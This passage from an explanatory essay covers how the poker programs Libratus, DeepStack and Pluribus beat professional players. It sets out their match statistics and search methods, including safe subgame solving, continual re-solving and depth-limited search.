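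When Chou admitted underestimating the program, Libratus was winning at 93 mbb/game, almost exactly the rate at which the 2015 team had beaten Claudico. Over the remaining 70,760 hands it won at 185 mbb/game. Luck may explain part of the difference, but the program was also repairing weaknesses in its strategy each night, and the players were tiring. Near the end, Kim said he had become upset one day and played "really bad", and the team planned to hurry through the last hands.

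The final margin may therefore overstate Libratus's advantage over fresh, motivated opponents. But the humans were already losing by almost $1 million after nearly 90,000 hands, according to Card Player's *Poker Pros Now Losing By Nearly 1 Million Chips Against Bot* (2017). That is about 110 mbb/game, which is hard to explain by luck or by fatigue in the last few days.

Brown and Sandholm give a *p*-value of 0.0002 for the final result. If the two sides had been equally good, either side would have gained a lead this large by luck in about one match in 5,000. The calculation treats hands as independent samples of the same contest, which was only roughly true because both sides changed their play.

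A *p*-value of 0.0002 puts the lead at about 3.7 standard errors, so one standard error was about 40 mbb/game. The 95 percent range for Libratus's true advantage is therefore about 69 to 225 mbb/game, and even the low end exceeds the 50 mbb/game that professionals consider sizable. Libratus easily passed the one-standard-deviation test that Card Player had described. The 2015 professionals would have passed it too, because they led Claudico by more than 1.6 standard errors. Their match would not have been a tie under the 2017 rules.

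Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually, as Brown and Sandholm point out, but those four results are less certain. Over 30,000 hands, the margin of error without duplicate dealing is at least 147 mbb/game. Kim's and McAulay's losses were both well within that margin.

### Whether the odds were wrong

Libratus's victory does not by itself show that the 4-to-1 odds against it were wrong. If a bookmaker's estimates are accurate, about one in five underdogs given a 20 percent chance will win. The result modestly favours the judgment of someone who had given Libratus a 50 percent chance, because that person assigned the actual outcome two and a half times as much probability. Checking whether bookmakers were well calibrated would take dozens of such matches, and there had been only a few.

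The size of the win is more revealing. Odds on the winner limit what the expected margin could have been, though they don't state it directly. Suppose a bettor knew exactly how good each side was, so that the only uncertainty was luck over 120,000 hands. With a standard error of 40 mbb/game, Libratus would have a 20 percent chance of finishing ahead if the humans' true advantage was about 34 mbb/game. It would then have about three chances in a million of winning by 147 mbb/game or more.

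Nobody could have known the players' strength that precisely, and a bettor who was less sure must have expected a larger human advantage to arrive at the same odds. Suppose instead that the bettor expected Libratus to be 92 mbb/game behind, as Claudico had been, with a standard deviation of 100 in that estimate. Combining this with luck gives a total standard deviation of

√(100² + 40²) ≈ 108 mbb/game.

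Libratus would then finish ahead about 20 percent of the time. The quoted odds therefore fit someone who expected a repeat of 2015 but allowed for a large error. That person would have given Libratus a little over a 1 percent chance of winning by as much as it did.

On either assumption, bettors misjudged the difference in skill, probably by more than 100 mbb/game. The 4-to-1 odds implied a human advantage of at least about 34 mbb/game, while Libratus's true advantage was probably at least 69. Les had thought a loss quite possible before the match, so he was closer than the bettors about who might win, but he too expected a much smaller margin.

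## How Libratus and DeepStack planned ahead with hidden cards

Libratus was much stronger than bettors expected, mainly because it could recompute its strategy during a hand. This is a form of search, and hidden cards had long been a sound technical reason to doubt that search would work in poker. The University of Alberta's DeepStack, which played its matches two months before Libratus, overcame the same difficulty with a different method.

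### Why looking ahead fails when moves are hidden

Chess search relies on each position having a value that doesn't depend on how the players reached it. That fails when moves are hidden. Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors, but Ann writes down her choice first and Ben then chooses without seeing it. If Ann searches one move ahead as a chess program would, she needs a value for each position she could create. She assumes that Ben will play well, which means choosing each option a third of the time. Against that strategy, rock, paper and scissors all average zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But if she does that, Ben can switch to paper and win every round. Brown and Sandholm, who give this example in their paper on Pluribus, call chess-style search "fundamentally broken" in games with hidden information.

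The value of zero was correct only while Ben mixed evenly, and he has a reason to change as soon as Ann favours one option. So the value of the position after Ann plays rock depends on how often she plays rock, which the search was supposed to determine.

Breaking the tie at random does not fix this. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) uses a version of the game in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. In equilibrium, each player plays rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent. Every option again averages zero against an opponent who plays that mix, so a player cannot work out the right percentages from those averages. If Ann broke the tie by choosing evenly, Ben could play rock every time. He would tie a third of the rounds, lose one point in a third and win two points in a third, for an average gain of a third of a point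 per round.

Searching to the end of the game removes the need to estimate values, but another difficulty remains. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates it with a coin game. Ann tosses a coin and only she sees how it lands. She can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or she can play on and have Ben guess how it landed. She pays him $1 if he is right, and he pays her $1 if he is wrong.

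Ben does better to guess heads 25 percent of the time and tails 75 percent than to guess each half the time, even though the guessing game looks symmetrical. When the coin lands heads, playing on then earns Ann an average of 75 − 25 = 50 cents, the same as selling. When it lands tails, playing on loses her an average of 50 cents, also the same as selling, so she averages zero overall whatever she does. If Ben guessed heads half the time, Ann could sell every head for 50 cents and play on with every tail for an average of nothing, which would earn her 25 cents a toss.

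If the selling prices are reversed, so that tails is the valuable side, Ben should guess heads 75 percent of the time instead. His best strategy changes even though the rules of the guessing game don't, because it depends on what Ann could have earned by selling. Similarly, how often a poker player should call a bet on the turn depends on what the opponent could have earned with each possible hand by betting differently earlier. So researchers could not split poker into smaller independent games, as they had done to help solve checkers.

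### Libratus's blueprint

Libratus started from a blueprint for the whole game, as Claudico had. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that abstraction reduced the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12. They chose most of the bet sizes from those used by earlier top programs, and an optimisation algorithm picked some of the sizes for the first few actions. On the first two betting rounds, Libratus treated every hand separately. On the third round it sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and on the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

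The program solved this smaller game with a sampling version of CFR, the self-play method described earlier. In each simulated hand, one player tried every available action and updated its regrets, while the other chose actions according to its current strategy. The two then swapped roles. For about the second half of the run, the program usually skipped actions that had done very badly, which made the calculation about three times faster.

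Libratus mostly played from its blueprint in the first two rounds, where the blueprint was detailed. From the third round on, it used the blueprint only to estimate how much a player could expect to earn with each hand.

### Solving the rest of the hand safely

When the turn card appeared, Libratus built a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, without grouping cards, and solved it to the end. It never had to stop at a depth limit and estimate a value, so it avoided the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example. It still faced the problem in the coin example, because the right strategy for the rest of a hand depends on parts of the game that the players never reached.

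Claudico's endgame solver had ignored this problem by assuming that its opponent had followed the blueprint. Suppose that in the coin game, a rough blueprint has Ann play on with three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. Ben guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits $1, which is always a mistake. If Ben assumes that Ann follows the blueprint, he calculates that 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5), or 60 percent, of the coins she plays on with are heads, so his best reply is to guess heads every time. Ann can then sell all her heads for 50 cents and win $1 by playing on with each of her tails. She averages 75 cents a toss, compared with at most 50 cents against Ben's original blueprint strategy.

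Safe subgame solving prevents this by adding a choice at the start of the part being solved. With each hand, Ann can take a fixed payment instead of entering, equal to what she could have earned with that hand against the blueprint. Here the payment is nothing for heads and 50 cents for tails. If Ben's new strategy let one of her hands earn more than its payment, she would enter with that hand and the solver would correct the strategy. No hand can therefore earn more against the final strategy than it could against the blueprint.

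Let *h* be the probability that Ben guesses heads, and suppose he never forfeits. Playing on with heads earns Ann (1 − *h*) − *h* = 1 − 2*h*, which must not exceed 0, so *h* must be at least one-half. Playing on with tails earns her 2*h* − 1, which must not exceed 0.5, so *h* must be at most three-quarters. Any value in this range is safe. One earlier method picks five-eighths, the value that keeps Ann's earnings as far as possible below whichever limit is closer.

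| Ben's strategy | How often he guesses heads | Most that Ann can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (tails 25%, forfeits 25%) | 50 cents |
| Unsafe solution | 100% | 75 cents |
| Safe solution | 62.5% | 37.5 cents |
| Optimal | 25% | 0 |

The safe solution improves on the blueprint but is still far from optimal, because its constraints are stricter than necessary. Libratus relaxed them in two ways.

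First, it allowed for mistakes the opponent must already have made. Ann can sell heads for 50 cents, so Ben can let her earn up to that much by playing on with heads without giving her a reason to do so. That lowers the minimum for *h* to one-quarter, and the safe range now includes the optimal strategy. In poker, a two and a seven of different suits is considered the worst starting hand, and a player should fold it at once. Earlier methods still defended against that hand later on, whereas Libratus could concentrate on hands its opponent was more likely to hold.

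Second, Libratus set the payments by estimating what each hand would be worth if both sides played well, rather than what it could earn against a flawed blueprint. In the coin game, those values are 50 cents for heads and −50 cents for tails. The constraints become 1 − 2*h* ≤ 0.5 and 2*h* − 1 ≤ −0.5. Only *h* = ¼ satisfies both, so knowing the right values is enough to find the right strategy.

A rough blueprint can supply good values even when its strategy is poor. Brown and Sandholm tested this on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em in which the second player should win about 37 mbb/game. An abstraction 0.02 percent of the game's size produced a strategy for that player that would lose 21 mbb/game to a perfect opponent. Yet the same abstraction estimated that the player should win 35 mbb/game, close to the true value. Poor estimates can make the new strategy worse than the blueprint, but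 only by a limited amount. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, one version of the method produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing only the subgames.

Libratus also used subgame solving to respond to unexpected bet sizes, which had led to Claudico's worst folds. From the third round on, it built and solved a new subgame each time its opponent bet, using the exact amount. It set the payment for each hand to the most the opponent could have earned with a bet size already in its strategy, so that the opponent should gain nothing by choosing an unusual size. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In a small test game, they left out one of three possible bet sizes. A program that rounded the missing bet to a nearby size was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game, compared with 119 for one that solved a new subgame.

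Brown and Sandholm also measured exploitability in three simplified games where unexpected bets could not occur. The figures are in mbb/game.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving helped in all three games, while unsafe solving was the best method in one and disastrous in another. Libratus still used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because the method often worked well and needed less information in advance. The safety guarantee therefore did not cover all of its play in the match.

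### Repairing gaps overnight

On the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets to sizes in its blueprint. The blueprint had many bet sizes for those rounds, so the rounding errors were smaller than Claudico's, but a professional could look for a size that Libratus handled badly.

The third part of the program reduced these errors during the match. Each day it identified the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals as a group had used most, and measured how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then chose three to work on, about as many as the available computers could handle in 24 hours. If the calculation for a size had converged by morning, Libratus added that size and its new response to the blueprint.

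The professionals, who studied Libratus every night for weaknesses, were thus revealing which gaps it needed to close. A re-raise size that worked one day might stop working soon after. This learning was narrower than studying how an opponent plays. Libratus counted bet sizes, which slightly qualifies its developers' statement that it ignored statistics about its opponents, but it did not estimate who bluffed too much or folded too often. For the most part, it computed responses meant to hold up against anyone who used the new size. Sometimes it used a riskier shortcut, computing a response to an opponent who always used that size, but it played the resulting strategy only if the opponent used it most of the time.

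### How much the search was worth

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 competition. Playing from the blueprint alone, Libratus lost by 8 mbb/game, with a 95 percent margin of error of 15, so the two programs were about equal. When they removed actions that the blueprint rarely chose, Libratus won by 18 ± 21 mbb/game.

With nested subgame solving, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/game. That was a large margin between top programs. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24 mbb/game. Libratus still won by 59 ± 28 mbb/game when it used only bet sizes that were already in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, so most of its lead did not come from confusing the older program with unfamiliar bets.

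These results help explain why outsiders underestimated Libratus. Its blueprint alone was no better than the previous champion, so the improvement came from search, and outsiders had few details about how that search worked.

### DeepStack's different answer

DeepStack computed a new strategy every time it had to act, without a blueprint. It used each strategy for one action and then discarded it. Its designers, Moravčík and colleagues, call this continual re-solving.

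Between decisions, DeepStack kept two lists. One, which poker players call a range, gave the probability that it held each possible hand, given how it had played so far. For example, if it always raised with a pair of aces but only one time in ten with a certain weak hand, then after a raise the weak hand became ten times less likely relative to the aces. The other list gave a value, taken from the previous calculation, for each hand the opponent might hold. Like Ann's payments in the coin game, these values stopped the new strategy from letting the opponent win too much with any hand.

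DeepStack updated the lists after its own actions and after new shared cards. When the opponent bet, it changed neither list and solved again from the actual pot, so it never had to round a bet to a preset size, even on the first two rounds.

Solving to the end of the hand that early would have taken far too long, so DeepStack stopped at a depth limit and estimated the values there with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The networks took in the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and produced a value for every hand either player might hold.

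Including the ranges solves the rock-paper-scissors problem. Suppose the solver's current plan for Ann is to play rock every time. A value function that takes this plan into account values each move against Ben's best reply, paper, so rock gets −1, paper 0 and scissors +1. The solver shifts Ann's plan towards scissors and gets new values from the function, which are now worse for scissors. As in the earlier Kuhn poker example, the plans keep swinging but their average approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move one-third of the time.

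On the first two betting rounds, DeepStack looked ahead to the end of the round and took its values from the networks. From the turn on, it solved to the end of the hand. This depth limit cut the number of decision points from about 10^160 to at most 10^17. DeepStack also considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all in. That left about 10^7 decision points, which it could solve in under five seconds.

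Moravčík and colleagues proved that without this restriction on bets, exploitability stays below

*k*₁*ε* + *k*₂ ÷ √*T*,

where *ε* is the largest error in the estimated values, *T* is the number of solving iterations, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. More accurate networks and longer calculations therefore bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as desired. The proof does not cover the faster version that played people, because that version considered only a few bets.

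The researchers trained the networks without using any hands played by people. For the turn network, they generated 10 million random situations and solved each one. They then used that network to help solve a million situations on the flop, which became the training examples for a second network.

### DeepStack's results and the dispute over its opponents

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three finishers. Eleven players completed all 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline.

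DeepStack won 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands. After AIVAT removed much of the luck, the estimate was 486 ± 40, more than 20 standard errors above zero. DeepStack won an average of 394 from the eleven players who finished and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, who won 515 mbb/game in chips but had an AIVAT estimate of a 70 ± 119 loss. Phil Laak, who had faced Polaris in 2007, lost 212 ± 143.

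New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players* reported that Sandholm said Libratus's opponents were better than DeepStack's, and that Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, conceded this. Nautilus reported that the casino professionals also thought DeepStack's competition was less fierce. Brown and Sandholm pointed out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in heads-up no-limit.

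The individual results support them. Two of the eleven finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/game, which is worse than folding every hand, which loses 750, even allowing for the margin of error. They may have been good at other forms of poker or stopped trying, since a player far behind the top three had nothing to gain. Participants could also play up to four hands at once. The six best finishers lost between 70 and 212 mbb/game, or 154 on average, although selecting them by their results makes the humans look somewhat stronger than they were.

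DeepStack's opponents also had less chance to find its weaknesses. Each played at most a tenth as many hands as each of Libratus's opponents, so they would probably have missed a flaw that took weeks to discover.

The researchers looked for such flaws with a test program called local best response, which is given the other program's strategy but not its cards. It estimates which hands its opponent probably holds, then picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. It had won more than 3,000 mbb/game from older programs that relied on abstraction, but it lost at least 350 mbb/game to DeepStack. It also won 2,403 mbb/game from a strategy that treated every hand separately but included only one bet size besides all-in. It did so by betting other amounts, so rounding bets was a serious weakness even without grouping hands. The test cannot prove that a program has no flaws, so DeepStack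 might still have had weaknesses that a more sophisticated opponent could exploit.

Brown and Sandholm wanted evidence that DeepStack could beat an earlier top program. They noted that nobody had shown this, although Baby Tartanian8 was available for testing. In their public question-and-answer session, they said they had again offered a match between the two programs in December 2017 and that the DeepStack team refused. They concluded that there was "no indication of it being even the second-best AI for the game".

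That was a rival team's view, and Moravčík and colleagues had already explained why they put little weight on matches between programs. Two programs can play a close match even when one is much more exploitable, as with the old limit programs. This is a good reason not to rank programs by such matches alone, but DeepStack could still have played one, and a clear loss to Baby Tartanian8 would have been informative.

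DeepStack has a better claim than Libratus to being the first program to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit by a statistically significant margin. But its matches did not show that it could beat the best specialists. Libratus beat four of them a few weeks later, winning 147 mbb/game.

### Computing power

Libratus's developers used about 25 million core hours, of which about 13 million went to experiments and testing, 6 million to the blueprint, 3 million to subgame solving and 3 million to the overnight repairs. Brown and Sandholm say that the blueprint and repairs used 196 nodes of the Bridges supercomputer, with 14 cores on each, or 2,744 cores in all. In the question-and-answer session, they said about 24 cores per node. Subgame solving used 50 nodes for each game in progress.

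DeepStack's researchers used 175 core years, or about 1.5 million core hours, to generate examples for the turn network, and half a year of graphics-processor time for the flop network. These figures exclude their experiments, so they are most fairly compared with the 6 million core hours used for Libratus's blueprint. During play, DeepStack ran on a single NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card and took an average of 3 seconds per action. Its human opponents averaged 15 seconds, though some were playing several hands at once. A program could therefore play no-limit at a professional level without using a supercomputer during play, provided that its developers had done enough work beforehand.

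### What the objection got right

The doubters were right that chess search would not carry over to poker, but a workable search was not far off. In 2014, Burch and two colleagues published a safe method originally meant to save memory by reconstructing parts of a strategy when needed. Within three years, two teams had independently turned versions of it into programs that beat professionals.

Some of this progress was visible before the Libratus match. *Card Player* reported that Brown posted the theory behind the program on the last day of play, but according to a note in Brown and Sandholm's paper, a version was on their web pages in 2016. A bettor who found it would have had good reason to think that Libratus could avoid some of the worst mistakes of its predecessor, Claudico.

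*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) later reported that search to a limited depth also worked in a range of games with hidden information besides poker. But the guarantees behind Libratus and DeepStack held only for two players. More players would also have greatly increased the computation needed to solve every hand to the end, as Libratus did, or to train networks on every player's range, as DeepStack's developers did.

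## Six-player poker: the reasons for doubt and what Pluribus did

After Libratus won, people could still expect professionals to stay ahead at hold'em only in games with more than two players. In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

### Forecasts from 2017 and memories from 2019

On the last day of the Libratus match, Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, predicted that it would be "a few years yet" before computers could play well against four or more players, because extra players made the game much more complex. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished the article containing his forecast. The Pluribus paper appeared two and a half years later, so he was about right.

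Brown made a more specific prediction in February 2017. He told Pempus, in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*, that six-player tables were still "a little bit beyond" Libratus, but he thought it could beat humans there "within two years" with "some minor improvements". *Science* received the Pluribus paper on 31 May 2019, about 27 months after the interview, so Brown was at most a few months too optimistic. But Pluribus needed a different kind of search, which was more than a minor improvement.

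Brown said in the same interview that Libratus's techniques generally worked well with more than two players, but he worried about how to measure the result. At a table with one program and five people, the people might collude, even unintentionally, and a perfect equilibrium player could still lose money. He thought it "not really feasible" to establish in such a game whether the program was better.

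In a public question-and-answer session in December 2017, someone asked Brown and Sandholm whether they planned to add more players. They answered only the other half of the question, which was about DeepStack. But in May 2018 they and Brandon Amos published the search method that Pluribus would use. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* covers only two-player zero-sum games, but it notes that "many of the ideas extend" to more players.

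Their comments after the event make success sound much less likely. "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime," Sandholm said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. According to the magazine, he had not believed at the time of the Libratus match that a program could do as well against more players. The quotation doesn't show when he had these doubts, and he had said almost the same thing about Libratus in 2017. By May 2018 he had co-authored a paper saying that the main ideas extended to more players. He could have written that and still doubted that they would beat professionals, but his recollection is poor evidence of what he expected shortly before Pluribus.

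In Lu (2019), *AI beats professionals at six-player Texas Hold 'Em poker*, Brown said many people had doubted that these techniques could beat top humans. In a *Nature* report quoted by Mind Matters' *Can the AI Poker Champ Improve Real-World Decisions?* (2019), he attributed the doubt to "a lot of AI researchers". He named none of them in either place. MIT Technology Review had made a similar claim during the Libratus match, so the doubt existed beforehand, but one article is too little evidence to tell how many researchers shared it. Brown himself had been optimistic since 2017.

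### Why equilibrium theory gave less help

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, however many people play. Efficient algorithms can find one in two-player zero-sum games. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time as the game grows. Brown and Sandholm explain that finding one in a zero-sum game with three players is at least as hard.

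Ann and Ben each name red or blue without knowing the other's choice. If both say red, Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If both say blue, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they differ, neither gets anything. This is not a zero-sum game, but it becomes one if a third player, Carl, pays all the winnings. Carl makes no decisions, so Ann and Ben still face the same problem. Adding a player like Carl turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. A fast method for all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player game, including those that nobody has a fast method for.

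The same game shows why CFR, the self-play method behind Libratus, loses its main guarantee. Over many rounds, CFR shrinks a player's average regret towards zero, which means that no single fixed strategy would have done noticeably better in hindsight. In two-player zero-sum games, this makes the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

Suppose that during self-play, Ann and Ben alternate between both saying red and both saying blue. Each averages 1.5. Ann would have averaged 1 by always saying red and 0.5 by always saying blue, so she has no regret, and neither does Ben. Each player's average strategy is to choose red or blue with equal probability. But if they play those strategies independently, they match only half the time and Ann averages 0.75. She could raise that to 1 by always saying red, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium even though neither player had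 any regret.

A further difficulty would remain even if every player could compute an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each choose an hour on a clock face and score the distance in hours to their nearest rival. If they stand at 12, 4 and 8, each scores 4, and nobody can gain by moving because any move would bring them closer to one of the others. This is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11.

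Now suppose each player works out an equilibrium alone. Ann picks the one with stands at 12, 4 and 8 and goes to 12. Ben picks 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 1. Carl picks 2, 6 and 10 and goes to 6. Ann and Ben are one hour apart and score 1 each, while Carl scores 5. All three followed an equilibrium strategy, but the combination is not an equilibrium, since Ann could score 3 by moving to 9 or 10. If each player chose an hour at random, the three stands would be evenly spaced only one time in 72, and almost never if the players could choose any point on the ring.

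The clock also shows how one player's mistake can hurt another. If the stands are at 12, 4 and 8 and Ben moves from 4 to 1, his score falls from 4 to 1, and so does Ann's. In heads-up poker, Ben's mistakes cannot hurt Ann if she plays an equilibrium, because whatever he loses she gains. In the heads-up game, their strategies also form an equilibrium even if Ann's comes from one equilibrium and Ben's from another.

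These arguments show that a six-player program could not rely on the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in heads-up play, but they do not show that it would play badly. Brown and Sandholm therefore set out to build a program that would consistently beat elite professionals in practice, rather than one that met a particular game-theoretic target.

There was already some reason to think this might work. Brown and Sandholm cite a 2014 doctoral thesis by R. Gibson at the University of Alberta as evidence that self-play had done reasonably well in some games with more than two players. Gibson also proved that in any finite game, CFR learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do, such as folding an unbeatable hand on the river. Once CFR has eliminated these actions, others may become bad in the same way, and it eliminates those too. This is much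 weaker than finding an equilibrium, but it holds for any number of players.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who did not work on Pluribus, told Scientific American that two-player techniques were already known to work "pretty well" with three players, but that it had not been clear they would be enough to reach the highest professional level. He said this after the result, but his account fits the earlier research. The doubt he described was narrower than the one Brown recalled.

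It also helped that poker, unlike the Lemonade Stand Game, gives players few chances to communicate and forbids them to collude. Facebook AI (2019) made this point when it announced Pluribus, and warned that self-play can still fail in very simple games that require coordination.

### The blueprint

Pluribus, like Libratus, computed a blueprint strategy for the whole game before it played anyone. It learned this strategy by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play and using no data from human games. To keep the calculation manageable, it considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and treated similar hands alike after the first betting round.

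Brown and Sandholm used a sampling version of CFR, as they had for Libratus, but made it forget its early mistakes sooner. In ordinary CFR, the first iteration, when play is completely random, still makes up one part in 1,000 of the regret totals after 1,000 iterations. Their version, Linear CFR, gives the second iteration twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on. After 1,000 iterations, the weights add up to

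1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500,

so the first iteration makes up only one part in 500,500. The program used this weighting only during the early part of the calculation, when it helps most. In 95 percent of iterations, it also skipped actions that had done extremely badly, except on the last betting round and where an action would end the hand.

Pluribus played directly from the blueprint only on the first betting round, and even then it searched for a better strategy if an opponent's bet was far enough from the sizes in the blueprint. From the flop on, it always searched.

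### Searching with four ways to continue

With six players, solving every hand to the end as Libratus did would have been far too slow, and training networks like DeepStack's might not have been feasible. Pluribus stopped its search early, as DeepStack had, but its search allowed every player to then choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this works, in the version where any win or loss involving scissors counts double. Ann could not find her equilibrium strategy by looking one move ahead when each position had a single value. Suppose she instead lets Ben choose, without seeing her move, whether to continue with always rock, always paper or always scissors.

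Let *r*, *p* and *s* be how often Ann plays rock, paper and scissors. Her average score is *p* − 2*s* if Ben continues with rock, 2*s* − *r* if he continues with paper, and 2*r* − 2*p* if he continues with scissors. The game is fair, so the best she can guarantee is zero, which means that none of the three may be negative. This requires

*r* ≥ *p* ≥ 2*s* ≥ *r*.

The chain begins and ends with *r*, so all its terms must be equal. Ann therefore plays rock and paper equally often and scissors half as often, which gives the equilibrium percentages of 40, 40 and 20.

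In poker, the choices are complete strategies for the rest of the hand. Pluribus used four: the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling and raising. In the 2018 paper, the researchers made the folding version by multiplying the blueprint's chance of folding by ten and then scaling all the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. If the blueprint folds 20 percent of the time, calls 50 percent and raises 30 percent, the folding version folds about 71 percent, calls 18 percent and raises 11 percent. If Pluribus planned to bluff too often, opponents in its search could switch to calling, and the plan would look worse.

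Four strategies can represent much of what skilled opponents might do, because players choose among them separately in each situation they can distinguish at the point where the search stops. Someone choosing among ten strategies in each of 100 situations has 10^100 possible combinations. With enough strategies, the method provably leads to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) calls it the key technique in Pluribus and says that very few strategies are enough in practice. It also says the method works with more than two players, based on experiments rather than a proof.

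Brown and Sandholm made two changes for Pluribus, described in the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). In the 2018 version, only the opponent could choose how to continue. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program too cautious, so in Pluribus the searching player could choose as well. Pluribus also began every search at the start of the current betting round instead of at its latest decision. It kept its own earlier actions fixed but allowed for opponents having played that round differently than it had assumed. The search was still "unsafe" in the sense described earlier, but this change reduced the risk.

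Pluribus also had to avoid giving away its cards. Before acting, it calculated what it would do with every hand it could hold, balanced its bluffs against its strong hands, and then looked up the action for the hand it actually had.

The researchers had already tested the search in heads-up no-limit in 2018 with a program called Modicum, which played against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, and Slumbot, the 2018 winner. The figures are in mbb/game with 95 percent margins.

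| How Modicum played | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per situation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several ways to continue | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from using any search at all, but only the full method beat both opponents. Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, and it mattered mainly because it needed so little computing power. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's, and it played on a four-core processor like those in ordinary laptops.

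### Five professionals and one program

In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played one copy of Pluribus. The 13 who took part had each won at least $1 million at poker. They included all four of Libratus's opponents (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou) and Greg Merson, the 2012 world champion. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days with blinds of $50 and $100. Everyone started each hand with 100 big blinds ($10,000), half the stack in the heads-up research format.

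The organisers gave every player an alias and told nobody who else was taking part, which made collusion harder. They also asked the players not to collude or use software to help them. The players could see which seat was Pluribus's, and Brown told Lu that its style would have made this obvious anyway, because it played its first few actions instantly. Most played four tables at once, and some got permission to play six.

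The professionals shared $50,000. Each earned $1 a hand, plus or minus half a cent for every mbb/game won or lost after adjustment for luck, with a minimum of 40 cents and a maximum of $1.60. Les estimated that he played 2,000 hands, which would pay between $800 and $3,200. The organisers cancelled out Pluribus's winnings when they divided the money, so the professionals again earned nothing extra as a group for beating the machine, though each had a reason to win chips from it.

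In a second experiment, Darren Elias, who held four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, the 2000 world champion, separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. Ferguson had agreed in 2006 that programs would eventually beat everyone. Each player received $2,000, and whoever did better got another $2,000. The copies had no information about who sat where and could not deliberately cooperate. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player no-limit player in the world, played the same format too late for the paper to include his result, but Facebook AI reported it.

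The win rates below are for Pluribus, in mbb/game, after AIVAT removed much of the luck. The *p*-values are one-tailed, so each gives the chance of Pluribus doing at least this well if it had no real advantage. The *p*-value for Loeliger is calculated from his win rate and standard error.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
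| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 |

Brown and Sandholm call 48 mbb/game a very high win rate for six-player no-limit against elite professionals. They estimate that AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine, so without it the standard error would have been around 75 mbb/game, too large for the result to mean much.

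Some of what Pluribus learned matched professional advice. It tried limping during self-play and gradually gave it up, except from the small blind. The dealer posts the small blind in heads-up play, so the limps that professionals had criticised in Claudico came from the one position where Pluribus kept limping. But Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals did. A player makes a donk bet by calling on one round and then opening the betting on the next, which many players consider a mistake. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals, said people "simply are not making" several of its plays "at all", especially its bet sizes.

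### How strong the evidence is

Pluribus's lead over the tables of five humans was 1.9 standard errors, so the 95 percent range for its true advantage runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. The range just includes zero because it allows for error in both directions. The one-tailed test is easier to pass because it checks only whether Pluribus was profitable. That was a reasonable thing for the experiment to check, but whether the result is statistically significant depends on which test is used.

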